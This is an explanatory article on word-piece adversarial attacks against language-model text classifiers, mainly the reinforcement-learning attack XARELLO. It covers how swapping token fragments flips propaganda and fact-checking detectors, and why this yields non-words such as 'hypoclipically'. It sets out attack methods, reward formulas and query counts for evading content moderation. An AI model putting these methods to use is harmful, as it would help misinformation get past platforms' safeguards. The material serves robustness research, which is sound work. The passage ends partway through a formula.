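# Word-piece attacks on text classifiers: why misspelt non-words fool the model and whether people can still read them

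## Text classifiers, word pieces and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as spam or not spam, propaganda or not. A word-piece attack changes that label by replacing a fragment of a word with another fragment, and the result is often not a real word. In *Know Thine Enemy* (2024), Przybyła, McGill and Saggion report that their attack program, XARELLO, changed "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically" in a sentence that a propaganda detector had flagged, and the detector passed the altered version. Researchers build such attacks to find the weak points of automatic content moderation before people who spread misinformation do. To be useful to those people, an altered text must both fool the classifier and remain readable, because readers won't be persuaded by a text they can't follow.

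### From sentence to label

A propaganda detector has to pick out sentences whose author tries to sway the reader by something other than an objective account of the facts, such as name-calling or flag-waving. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, split 371 newspaper articles into sentences. Professional annotators had already marked passages in these articles that used any of 14 propaganda techniques. The researchers labelled each sentence 1 if it overlapped a marked passage and 0 otherwise, which gave about 29% of the sentences a 1. A classifier trained on 12,675 of these sentences gives any new sentence a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, typically 0.5, turns the score into a label.

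Many such classifiers start from BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. The first stage uses unlabelled text, in this case 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The text is cut into units called tokens, and the training program picks 15% of them at random. It blanks out most of the chosen tokens, replaces some with random ones and leaves the rest unchanged. The model then has to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. For any position in a sentence, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

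The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the pretrained model into a classifier. The model condenses the text into one vector C, and a new output layer with weights W converts that vector into label probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ). Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters together.

Experiments in this field use masked language models both as targets and as tools for the attacker. The victim classifier, which is the model under attack, is often a fine-tuned BERT, while an ordinary BERT generates replacements that suit the context.

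The victim classifiers are not especially good at spotting propaganda even before an attack. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion measured them by F-score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are propaganda with the share of propaganda sentences that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. BERT scored 0.64, and Gemma 7B, a much larger model from Google, scored 0.68.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a word

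A neural network works on numbers, so it needs a fixed list of units, each with its own number. A list of whole words cannot cover every word in use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that translation models of the time typically had lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words, while new names, compounds and inflected forms keep appearing. A bigger list does not fix this. In their English–German test, a model with 300,000 English words scored zero on words absent from its training data, unless it could fall back on a bilingual dictionary.

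Sennrich and colleagues instead built the list out of word fragments, using a method called byte pair encoding. The method starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair of units in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this a set number of times. In their toy dictionary ("low", "lowest", "newer", "wider"), "l" and "o" merge into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low", and "e" and a final "r" into "er". Common words end up as single units, while rare ones stay in fragments. On rare words, the resulting model scored 41.8 out of 100, against 36.8 for the dictionary fallback. On words that were not in the training text, the dictionary fallback scored slightly higher (36.8 against 33.6).

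BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 such fragments, known as word pieces or subword tokens. Its tokenizer, WordPiece, cuts text into these pieces before the text reaches the model. According to *DPRK-BERT* (2021), a paper on a language model for North Korean text, WordPiece builds its vocabulary from the frequencies of character sequences, much as byte pair encoding does.

*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes tokenization in two steps. The tokenizer first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Then, for each word, it cuts off the longest vocabulary piece that matches the beginning and does the same with what is left. The name "johanson", for instance, may be split into "johan" and "son". The second piece carries a mark to show that it continues a word, so the ending "son" and the word "son" are separate vocabulary entries with separate numbers.

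If no piece fits some part of a word, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token. This need not happen often, because, as *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out, a vocabulary that includes every individual character can represent any string built from those characters.

This procedure doesn't check whether a word exists. Suppose the vocabulary holds "johan", "son" and otherwise only single letters. The name "johanson" splits into "johan" and "son", but if someone types "jhoanson", the longest match at the start is "j", followed by "h", "o", "a", "n" and "son". The model receives a very different sequence, with six pieces instead of two, though a person would see the same name with two letters swapped. Song and colleagues call subword units a midpoint between words and characters that retains linguistic meaning, as a stem or suffix does. This is true of many pieces,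 but merging is based on frequency, and Sennrich and colleagues acknowledge that some of their splits produce parts that mean nothing on their own.

### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model changes its decision although the right answer has not changed. For a text x with true label y and a classifier f, the altered text x* is an adversarial example if f(x*) differs from f(x) while y is still the correct label for x*. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 that noise too faint to notice could change how a network classified a picture. In text, readers can see every changed letter, so "slightly" needs a different measure.

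In their 2023 experiments, Przybyła and colleagues used a sentence that opened "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to praise the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. A small neural classifier correctly labelled it propaganda, with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" was enough to make the classifier label the sentence clean, with 54.65% certainty. The change alters the logic slightly, but the sentence still contains the loaded word "hysteria", which is the reason for the propaganda label.

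Attacks differ in the size of the unit they change. The invented headline "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!", from *Know Thine Enemy*, can illustrate most of them. A character-level attack alters single letters, for example changing "causes" to "cuases". DeepWordBug, a program from 2018, does this by substituting, removing, inserting or reordering letters. A word-level attack replaces a whole word, for example "causes" with "provokes". A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole sentence, for example as "Orange juice kills the people who drink it!" SCPN, an older program, produces its paraphrases with a purpose-built neural model. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) got rephrasings from a large language model and then split them into separate edits, so that an attack need not adopt the whole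 rewrite.

A word-piece attack falls between the character level and the word level. It replaces one token of a word that the tokenizer has split into several, producing strings such as "hypoclipically". A reader cannot always tell from the string which method produced it, since XARELLO also turned "menace" into "meace", which looks like an ordinary dropped letter.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the classifier's output. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its weights, and can calculate which parts of the input affect the decision most.

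Black-box access is enough to do a lot of damage. The attack that found "Given" is BERT-ATTACK, which Li, Ma and colleagues introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020). It first looks for the words on which the decision hangs. For each word w in a sentence S, it blanks the word out and records how far the victim's raw score o for the correct label y falls:

I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w blanked out)

It then goes down the list, starting with the largest drop, and tries the replacements that a masked language model rates most likely at that position until the label flips. Most words are single tokens, so the program can use the model's top candidates directly. For a rare word cut into several pieces, it has to combine candidates for each piece, and 20 candidates for each of three pieces make 8,000 combinations. The attack cut the accuracy of a BERT trained to detect fake news from 97.8% to 15.5% by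 changing only 1.1% of the words. It needed an average of 1,558 queries per article, which a real service might well refuse to answer.

### The BODEGA score

An attack that replaced the whole text with a recipe for soup would probably change the label too. A count of flipped decisions is therefore not enough, and the usual fix is to set a minimum similarity and report how far accuracy drops among texts that respect it. Przybyła and colleagues objected that nobody has a principled way to choose that minimum, least of all for something as subtle as credibility. Their benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers, BODEGA, makes similarity part of the grade. For an original text x and its altered version x*:

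BODEGA score = confusion score × semantic score × character score

The confusion score is 1 if the victim's decision changed and 0 if it did not. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a neural model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning, and it runs from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). The character score uses the Levenshtein or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

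character score = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

An attack's grade is the average over all the texts it had to alter, with each failure scored as zero. BODEGA has two settings. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label in any way, while a targeted attack must start from a non-credible text that the classifier correctly flagged. In both settings, the attacker can send unlimited queries, sees the classifier's numerical score as well as its label, and has the training data and a general description of the model. Przybyła and colleagues call this grey-box access and concede that platforms currently reveal almost none of this information, so the test conditions are easier for the attacker than those of a live service.

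The score has since served as the ranking measure in a public competition, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (2024). Its three factors also show what each kind of attack gives up. These are the untargeted results on propaganda detection from the 2023 benchmark, averaged over four victim classifiers:

| Attack | Unit changed | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score |
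|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| BERT-ATTACK | words | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| SCPN | sentences | 54% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Letter changes stay closest to the original text but flip only about a quarter of the classifier's decisions. SCPN's paraphrases flip more than half but depart far from the original meaning. Their low score is partly due to the scoring formula, because even a perfectly faithful paraphrase in different words would lose many points on the character score. Using a larger victim model does not reliably lower attack scores. In targeted attacks on a fact-checking classifier, the best score was 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against Gemma 7B.

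The orange-juice headline has 35 characters, including spaces. Changing "causes" to "cuases" takes two substitutions, so the character score is 1 − 2/35 = 0.943. Changing it to "provokes" takes six edits and lengthens the headline to 37 characters, so the character score is 1 − 6/37 = 0.838. Suppose that both versions fool the classifier, and that BLEURT rates the misspelling at 0.80 and the synonym at 0.90 (values assumed for illustration). The overall score is then 1 × 0.80 × 0.943 = 0.754 for the misspelling and 1 × 0.90 × 0.838 = 0.754 for the synonym, so it doesn't distinguish a headline containing a non-word from one in correct English.

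None of the three factors measures grammar. Deleting one letter from the original to get "Drinking orange juice cause DEATH!" would lower the character score by only a thirty-fifth. Bad grammar can lower the grade through BLEURT if it also lowers the estimate of meaning, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. In a long news article, a mangled word barely changes even the character score, because the edit distance is divided by the length of the whole text.

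Some ungrammatical adversarial examples score highly. Przybyła and colleagues manually checked the 20 highest-scoring propaganda examples that BERT-ATTACK had produced against their smallest classifier. Five differed from the original only in typographic details such as punctuation or apparent typos. Four had faulty grammar, such as "in their attempt to explained it away".

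## The XARELLO attack and its ungrammatical output

Most attack programs, including BERT-ATTACK, start from nothing on each new text. But when an organisation spreads misinformation for years, its staff remember what got through. Przybyła and colleagues give Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example of a large operation that can build up this experience, and they designed XARELLO to imitate one. The program first trains against one victim classifier, learning which changes tend to flip its decisions. It then applies what it has learned to new texts.

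XARELLO stands for "eXploring Adversarial examples using REinforcement Learning Optimisation". Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to get more reward. Vijayaraghavan and Roy had already used the method in 2019 to find effective word substitutions against a simpler network that classified sentiment and news. Przybyła and colleagues separate a practice period, which they call adaptation, from the attack itself, and they present this split as new, at least for misinformation.

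### State, action and reward

The program chooses each move based on the state, which consists of the current text, split into tokens, and the victim's decision on the original text. The state includes the original decision because changing a "propaganda" verdict to "clean" requires different edits from changing "clean" to "propaganda".

An action is a pair (j, k), where j is the position of the token to replace and k selects one of 20 replacement candidates. The candidates come from a BERT model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. BERT receives the text with no tokens masked, and XARELLO takes the 20 tokens that BERT rates most likely at each position, excluding the original. A 30-token sentence therefore has 600 possible actions.

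Each XARELLO action replaces exactly one token, whether that token is a whole word or a piece of one. The same kind of action that changes "causes" to "provokes" can also replace a fragment in the middle of a longer word, leaving both ends unchanged.

After every action, the program submits the new text to the victim and works out the reward. A flipped label earns 1. An attempt to replace one of the technical markers that BERT adds to a text, for instance at its start, costs 1. In all other cases the reward depends on how far the victim's score has moved:

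reward = [p(new text) − p(previous text)] × [1 − 2f(x)]

Here p is the probability the victim assigns to the non-credible label, and f(x) is its decision on the original text, 1 for non-credible and 0 for credible. Suppose the victim flagged a sentence as propaganda with a probability of 0.90, and a replacement lowers this to 0.70. Since f(x) is 1, the second bracket equals −1, and the reward is (0.70 − 0.90) × (−1) = 0.20. If the victim originally labelled the sentence credible, the second bracket equals +1, so a rise in p gives a positive reward. The program is therefore rewarded for partial progress, which matters because a single replacement usually doesn't flip the label.

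The reward depends only on how the victim's output changes. A replacement that wrecks the grammar or creates a non-word gets the same reward as a perfect synonym if it moves the victim's score by the same amount. The researchers apply BODEGA's similarity measures only to the finished examples, not during training. Only the candidate list limits how much nonsense the program produces, since BERT favours tokens that suit the context.

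### Practice, then attack

During adaptation, XARELLO makes up to five replacements to try to flip a text's label, in a run that Przybyła and colleagues call an episode. In their illustration, the program changes "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" to "Drinking orange juice provokes DEATH!", then replaces "Drinking" with "Consuming", then "provokes" with "brings". The text then returns to its original form, and the program tries again. Each text gets five episodes, and the program works through the whole practice set 20 times.

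What it learns is a function Q(s, a), which estimates the reward to expect, now and later, from taking action a in state s. A neural network calculates this estimate in several steps:

1. Another copy of BERT reads the current text and produces 768 numbers for each token position, which describe the token in its context.
2. The network adds 300 numbers that describe the candidate. They come from fastText, an older language tool that gives a string the same description wherever it occurs.
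3. A small layer condenses these 1,068 numbers to eight.
4. A final layer turns the eight numbers into one value. There are two such layers, one for each original label.

BERT accounts for 110 million of the network's parameters, and the added layers for 8,570. The network calculates the values of all possible actions at once, so the program can rank several hundred replacements without sending any of them to the victim classifier.

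After an action, the training procedure compares the network's estimate with a target and adjusts the network to reduce the gap:

target = reward + 0.5 × (highest Q value in the new state)

With a factor of 0.5, a success one step away counts for half as much as an immediate one, so the program favours short routes. At the start of adaptation it picks all its actions at random, which produces a wide range of outcomes to learn from. The random share falls to 10% over roughly the first third of training and then stays there.

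In the attack phase, the researchers freeze the network, and the program always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It first makes ten attempts of up to 5 replacements each. If none works, it makes five attempts of up to 10 replacements, then two of up to 25, and finally one of up to 50. For long texts, these limits are five times higher. The program penalizes replacements it has already tried on the same text to avoid repeating itself, and it stops at the first success.

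This schedule favours small edits by allowing large ones only after small ones have failed. The last attempt allows about two replacements for every word in the average propaganda sentence, which has 24 words according to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*.

### Four tasks and three victims

The researchers tested XARELLO on the four tasks of the BODEGA benchmark, all in English. In propaganda detection, the classifier reads single sentences. In fact-checking, it receives a claim with evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. In rumour detection, it reads a whole Twitter thread and decides whether a rumour started it, and in the news task it decides whether an article comes from a heavily partisan source. Fact-checking inputs average 41 words, Twitter threads 320 and news articles 709.

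Each task had three victims. One was a BiLSTM, a small network with about a million parameters that reads a text in both directions. The others were a fine-tuned BERT and the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's GEMMA. The researchers adapted the attack separately to each victim on each of the four tasks. Each of these 12 adaptations took 18 to 42 hours on a single graphics processor and used 1,670 to 3,200 texts that the victim had not been trained on. They then ran the attacks on about 400 other texts per task, the same ones as in the earlier benchmark.

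The XARELLO paper compares the attack with BERT-ATTACK, DeepWordBug and an untrained copy of XARELLO, labelled "raw". The raw version has the same candidates and the same attack schedule as the trained one, so any difference between their results must come from training. The comparison with BERT-ATTACK may slightly favour XARELLO, because the BERT-ATTACK scores match those in the 2023 benchmark, for which Przybyła and colleagues had switched off that program's slow procedure for combining word pieces.

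### The propaganda results against BERT

The "hypoclipically" sentence comes from an attack on BERT's propaganda detector, so the scores for this pairing matter most here. These are the results of the untargeted test:

| Attack | Decisions changed | Semantic score | Character score | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 36.3% | 0.794 | 0.962 | 0.278 | 27.4 |
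| BERT-ATTACK | 69.7% | 0.678 | 0.902 | 0.429 | 80.2 |
| XARELLO, untrained | 76.9% | 0.562 | 0.772 | 0.360 | 89.8 |
| XARELLO, trained | 96.2% | 0.606 | 0.834 | 0.512 | 30.2 |

XARELLO scores higher than BERT-ATTACK (0.512 to 0.429) entirely because it succeeds more often. It flipped the label of 400 of the 416 sentences, while BERT-ATTACK flipped 290. BERT-ATTACK's examples stay closer to the original on both measures of similarity.

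A failed attack scores zero, so dividing the overall BODEGA score by the success rate gives the average score of the successful examples alone. This average is 0.53 for XARELLO, 0.62 for BERT-ATTACK and 0.77 for DeepWordBug. XARELLO's successful examples are therefore the worst of the three on average, although its overall score is by far the best.

XARELLO's lower average doesn't prove that it does worse on the same sentence. BERT-ATTACK's average covers only the sentences it flipped, which may well have been the easy ones. XARELLO's average also includes over a hundred sentences on which BERT-ATTACK probably failed. XARELLO would get its published average if it matched BERT-ATTACK's 0.62 on 290 easy sentences and averaged about 0.31 on the other 110. A comparison restricted to the sentences that both attacks flipped would settle this, but the researchers do not report one.

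Training has a clearer effect. The trained version succeeds more often than the untrained one, needs a third of the queries and stays closer to the original on both measures. The reward ignores similarity, but similarity probably improves because the trained program has learned where the victim is weak and so needs fewer replacements, which leaves more of the text intact.

The low similarity also depends partly on the victim model. Against GEMMA, on the same propaganda task, XARELLO scored higher than BERT-ATTACK on meaning (0.748 against 0.695) and on characters (0.920 against 0.906), and its BODEGA score reached 0.697. GEMMA, the largest victim, was therefore the easiest of the three to attack on this task. BERT was the hardest, and XARELLO seems to have needed heavier edits to fool it.

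In the targeted test, which is closer to a real propagandist's situation, XARELLO's lead over BERT-ATTACK nearly disappears. XARELLO scored 0.523, BERT-ATTACK 0.503 and DeepWordBug 0.501. XARELLO still flipped the most labels (90.7%, against 78.7% for BERT-ATTACK), but again with lower similarity on both measures. The published success rates are all consistent with a test set of 75 sentences, and a lead of 0.02 on so few sentences is weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

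### Fact-checking and long news articles

XARELLO did best on fact-checking. Against BERT it flipped 99.5% of the decisions and scored 0.773, compared with 0.535 for BERT-ATTACK. Here it also stayed closer to the original text, with a semantic score of 0.800 to BERT-ATTACK's 0.726. It averaged 7.4 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK averaged 146.7. Against the BiLSTM, XARELLO needed 5 queries and BERT-ATTACK needed 133. Przybyła and colleagues argue that a platform is far more likely to let a user send 5 similar messages in a row than 133.

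These averages exclude the queries XARELLO makes during training. On the fact-checking task, it went through 3,200 texts 20 times, taking at least five steps per text each time, for a minimum of 320,000 steps. Each step requires a new score from the victim model. The real total must be considerably higher, because early in training most texts used nearly all of their 25 steps. At a saving of about 139 queries per text, an attacker would have to attack at least 2,300 texts to save as many queries as the training used.

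The researchers assume that the attacker already has experience with the current classifier, and they note that whether this holds depends on how often the platform updates its model. Their later paper on language-model rewrites, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, adds that frequent updates might make the learning phase impossible.

During practice, XARELLO also needs the victim's probability score after every replacement, but a live service would normally reveal only its decision. The decision is enough during the attack itself, because the frozen network no longer learns from rewards. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) cite the need for probabilities as a limitation of XARELLO. They did not test XARELLO, but they tested fact-checking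 systems that look up evidence and then use a large language model to judge the claim against older attacks that change words or letters. These attacks, which they had to prepare on a substitute model, succeeded at most 3.90% of the time. This suggests that XARELLO's scores against single classifiers are a poor guide to how it would fare against current systems.

On long news articles, XARELLO did worse than BERT-ATTACK even under the benchmark's generous conditions. Against BERT, it scored 0.341 to BERT-ATTACK's 0.601 and flipped 58.3% of the decisions, compared with 96.5%. Training made almost no difference, since the untrained version scored 0.340. BERT-ATTACK also did slightly better against the BiLSTM and GEMMA.

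Przybyła and colleagues attribute the failure to the length of the articles. An article often fills the whole window of 512 tokens, which gives 512 × 20 = 10,240 possible actions, and during practice the program can make only five replacements before the text resets. It therefore rarely flips the label and rarely receives the reward of 1, from which it would learn most. They suggest longer practice episodes for such texts.

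In rumour detection, the other task with long texts, XARELLO's lead over BERT-ATTACK varied with the model attacked. XARELLO more than doubled BERT-ATTACK's score against the BiLSTM (0.650 versus 0.292), but led by much less against BERT (0.227 versus 0.181) and barely led against GEMMA.

### What the altered sentences look like

The researchers also read 67 successful examples from the targeted propaganda test against BERT to see how the scores translated into actual sentences. If that test contained 75 sentences, XARELLO changed BERT's classification of 68 of them, so the sample includes almost all of its successes.

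Their main finding is that XARELLO relies heavily on replacing pieces of words. Some of the results are clear non-words, meaning strings that are not in the English lexicon and do not pass for English either. Others differ from the original word by only a letter or two. Another kind looks like a rare or archaic word, because it follows the spelling and sound rules of English. Psychologists call such a string a pseudoword. The following table lists the non-words that the researchers print, with the edit distance from the original added:

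| Original word | XARELLO's version | Edit distance | The researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| worsen | badn | 5 | makes the sentence ungrammatical |
| reeling | poiseding | 5 | makes the sentence ungrammatical |
| credibly | nowredibly | 3 | makes the sentence ungrammatical |
| menace | meace | 1 | looks similar to the original |
| blatently | bratently | 1 | looks similar to the original |
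| hypocritically | hypoclipically | 2 | looks similar to the original |
| colluded | copoluded | 2 | looks similar to the original |
| vocations | vassations | 3 | looks like a rare or archaic word |

(The misspelling "blatently" was already in the news article.)

The boundaries between these groups are loose. "Nowredibly" and "vassations" differ equally from their original spellings, yet the researchers treat one as a clear error and the other as a possible word. "Hypoclipically" could as easily count as a pseudoword, since it is pronounceable and ends like an English adverb. The word "ungrammatical" also covers two faults here. A sentence with "hypoclipically" has correct syntax and one misspelt word, whereas some of XARELLO's other sentences have broken syntax.

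A real word can distort a sentence more than a non-word does. In one example, XARELLO changed "doctors are warning that it will be continuing to spread and worsen" so that it ends "continuing to slow and badn". A reader might well guess that "badn" is related to getting worse, but replacing "spread" with "slow" nearly reverses the warning.

XARELLO also replaces whole words with vaguer ones. It changed "that type of injustice" to "that type of work", "his aggressive behaviour" to "his own behaviour", and "vicious comments" to "his comments". "New" and "big" are among its most common substitutes for emotive words. The researchers describe this as a form of semantic bleaching, in which a word with a weak, general meaning replaces one with a strong, specific meaning. About half of these replacements broke the grammar, as when "treated as criminals" became "treated as it" and "from the american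 people" became "from the my us". In one sentence, "reported on a gaping hole in" became "reported on a in". XARELLO has no action for deleting words, and the researchers don't explain how "gaping hole" disappeared.

Unlike a misspelling, bleaching can remove the words that make a sentence propaganda, such as "vicious" and "aggressive", so the altered sentence may no longer deserve that label. If so, the classifier's new label is correct, and the altered text is not strictly an adversarial example. BODEGA still counts it as a successful attack because the benchmark assumes that a sufficiently similar text keeps its label.

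### "Ungrammatical, but still effective"

The researchers suggest that readers may not notice some of these misspellings, such as "hypoclipically". They cite a 2022 reading study by Huebert and Cleary for the view that a word's first and last letters contribute more to recognition than the others. They conclude that adversarial examples "may therefore be ungrammatical, but still effective".

The researchers' own examples only partly fit this suggestion. The four near-copies and "vassations" keep both the first and last letters of the original word. "Badn", "poiseding" and "nowredibly", the three that the researchers call clear failures, keep only the last. So if exterior letters do help readers, they help with only some of XARELLO's non-words. The argument doesn't apply when "slow" replaces "spread" or "work" replaces "injustice", because a reader easily recognises the new word but understands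 a different meaning.

The researchers selected all 67 examples because they were effective against the classifier. Nobody showed them to readers, so we don't know whether any would be effective with people. Elsewhere in the same analysis the researchers are more doubtful, writing that XARELLO may rely too strongly on replacing pieces of words, with results that real readers may not accept. They propose ways of making its output more grammatical, including a penalty for strings that are missing from a dictionary and further training on human feedback.

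The sample also covers only one task and one victim, and it comes from the pairing that gave XARELLO its lowest semantic score on propaganda (0.633 in the targeted test, compared with 0.676 against GEMMA and 0.725 against the BiLSTM). XARELLO's fact-checking examples stayed much closer to the original text and may contain fewer mangled words, but the researchers did not analyse them. They also do not report how many of the 67 examples fall into each group, so readers cannot tell from the analysis whether near-copies such as "meace" are typical of XARELLO or rare.

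The scores suggest that the four near-copies may be unusually close to the originals. In the targeted test, XARELLO's average character score against BERT was 0.889. For a sentence of 150 characters, roughly the average length in this task, that corresponds to about 17 edits. Changing "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically" takes two edits and would leave the score at 0.987. The typical altered sentence must therefore differ from its original by much more than one slightly misspelt word. The researchers list the four near-copies as single words, without their sentences, so readers can't see what else XARELLO changed.

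A blind comparison by human judges would have helped. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, by the same team, includes one in which two linguists judged altered texts for meaning and naturalness, but XARELLO was not among the attacks compared.

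## Why swapping word pieces produces non-words and archaic-looking forms

"Badn" looks like gibberish until you split it into "bad" and "n". The original word was "worsen", which splits into "worse" and "n". XARELLO apparently replaced "worse" with "bad", one of the tokens that BERT rated likely at that position, and the "n" stayed where it was. Przybyła and colleagues do not print the points at which the tokenizer cut these words, so this is a reconstruction, but the other non-words in their list fit the same pattern:

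| Original and altered word | Shortest stretch that differs | Letters left intact |
|---|---|---|
| worsen → badn | worse → bad | -n |
| reeling → poiseding | reel → poised | -ing |
| credibly → nowredibly | c → now | -redibly |
| hypocritically → hypoclipically | rit → lip | hypoc-, -ically |
| vocations → vassations | oc → ass | v-, -ations |
| colluded → copoluded | l → po | co-, -luded |
| blatently → bratently | l → r | b-, -atently |
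| menace → meace | n → nothing | me-, -ace |

Any two strings can be lined up like this, so the table doesn't prove where the cuts were. In "menace", the replaced piece must have been longer than "n", because XARELLO cannot delete a token. It may have swapped "men" for "me". The first three rows are stronger evidence because the new letters spell English words, and two of those words would nearly fit the sentence without the old ending, as in "is already poised over the revelations" and "has been now accused".

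BERT's vocabulary probably explains why these three words lost their beginnings. It marks only the pieces that continue a word, so a piece that starts a word has the same entry as the whole word with that spelling. BERT's most likely candidates for the first piece of a split word can therefore include complete words that fit the sentence, while its candidates for a middle piece are more likely to be other fragments, such as "lip" for "rit".

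### One position at a time

When BERT ranks candidates for a single position, such as the middle of "hypocritically", it takes into account the pieces on both sides. But often only one piece fits well between them. Hardly any other English word starts with "hypoc" and ends in "ically". XARELLO excludes the original piece and takes the next 20, however improbable they are. If the original has 99.9% of the probability, the 20 candidates share at most the remaining 0.1%.

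A minimum probability would remove some of these weak candidates. Li and colleagues tried one in BERT-ATTACK on film reviews, and it weakened the attack only slightly. The victim's accuracy under attack was 12.4% with the minimum and 11.4% without it, and the minimum reduced the average number of queries from 454 to 440. However, most of the words in such a test are single tokens, so the result may not apply to fragments. The XARELLO paper describes no minimum.

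Both attacks also leave the original token visible when BERT ranks the candidates. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat". If "cat" is blanked out, "dog" fits just as well, whereas a visible "cat" steers BERT towards words of similar meaning. This makes sense for whole words, and the swap of "bad" for "worse" seems to be an example, but a fragment like "rit" has no meaning of its own to preserve.

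Swapping two pieces of the same word can also produce a non-word, even when each swap alone would produce a real one. Suppose a tokenizer splits "inventor" into "invent" and "or". BERT might offer "act" for the first piece, which gives "actor", and "ory" for the second, which gives "inventory". Making both swaps gives "actory". Przybyła and colleagues describe their candidate list as pre-computed, which suggests that BERT ranks the candidates for each piece while the other original pieces are still in place.

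BERT's training has the same limitation. *XLNet* (2019), a paper on a rival model, illustrates it with the sentence "New York is a city". If both "New" and "York" are blanked out, BERT learns by maximising

log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

Neither term connects "York" to "New", though BERT can still learn that each goes with "city". This design is meant to limit computation. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, two blanks have 900 million possible pairs, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that treating the blanks as independent keeps the calculation tractable.

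More accurate predictions would not solve this. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example for newer models that generate text by filling several blanks at once. Two blanks should be filled with either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". A model that gives each title a 50% chance will also give "Harry" and "Star" 50% each in the first blank, and "Potter" and "Wars" 50% each in the second. If it fills the blanks independently, half of its answers will be "Harry Wars" or "Star Potter".

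Hersche, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, list words made of several tokens among the structures that these models break. To fix this, they add a step that XARELLO lacks, in which a second, smaller language model builds each short block from left to right, so that each choice depends on the one before.

### No check on the joined word

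XARELLO never looks up the joined string in a dictionary, and its reward doesn't account for spelling, so training doesn't teach it to avoid non-words. An attacker with white-box access could calculate the new piece instead of choosing it from a candidate list, but that wouldn't check whether the joined string is a real word either.

TextAttack, a library of published attacks, does filter the candidates. Its *word swap masked lm* module rejects any candidate that is only a continuation piece if the word to be replaced is a single token. This stops fragments from replacing whole words, but the filter doesn't apply to words that the tokenizer has split.

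Besides a dictionary penalty and human feedback, Przybyła and colleagues suggest checking how likely the word sequences in the altered text are and using similarity of meaning to guide whole-token replacements.

### BERT-ATTACK's search through combinations

BERT-ATTACK treats a split word as a unit. For a word of t pieces with K candidates each, it does the following:

1. It lists every way of choosing one candidate per piece, which gives K^t combinations.
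2. It joins the pieces of each combination into a string.
3. It runs the combinations through BERT and calculates their perplexity.
4. It keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity as candidates for the whole word.

A word split into four pieces, with 20 candidates for each piece, has 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 possible combinations. XARELLO's method allows 4 × 20 = 80 single swaps for the same word. Przybyła and colleagues say they left out special treatment of split words to keep the number of possible actions small. A 30-token sentence has 600 possible actions, and treating a single four-piece word as BERT-ATTACK does would add 160,000 more.

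The amount of computation grows quickly with K. OpenAttack, another attack library, uses k = 36 by default. If this is the number of candidates per piece, a four-piece word has 1,679,616 combinations. TextAttack's documentation warns that the attack "is super slow" and recommends using fewer candidates.

Yet the word-piece procedure added little time on average in Li and colleagues' tests. The attack took 16.0 seconds per film review with the procedure and 14.2 seconds without it. At an assumed speed of 1,000 combinations a second, BERT would take 160 seconds to score every combination for a single four-piece word. Either the program rarely attacked such words, or it did not score every combination.

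The procedure also made the attack somewhat stronger. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the victim's accuracy fell to 5.1% with the procedure and 7.1% without it. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it fell to 11.9% and 14.7%. Similarity of meaning was slightly higher with the procedure in both tests (0.77 against 0.74, and 0.68 against 0.63). But the version without it skipped split words, and Li and colleagues did not compare the ranking with single-piece swaps like XARELLO's. They also do not report how many of the chosen combinations were real words.

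### Why the best-ranked combination can be a non-word

Some non-words get through because the program keeps a fixed number of combinations. If fewer than 20 of the 160,000 strings are English words, the 20 it keeps must include non-words, however good the scoring is.

The scoring itself is also a poor test of whether a string is a word. An ordinary language model calculates the probability of a text from left to right, each token given the ones before it. A masked language model cannot do this directly, so *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood or PLL. It blanks out one token at a time, takes the probability that the model gives to the missing token, and adds up the logarithms:

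PLL = sum over all tokens of log P(token | all other tokens)

pseudo-perplexity = exp(−PLL ÷ number of tokens)
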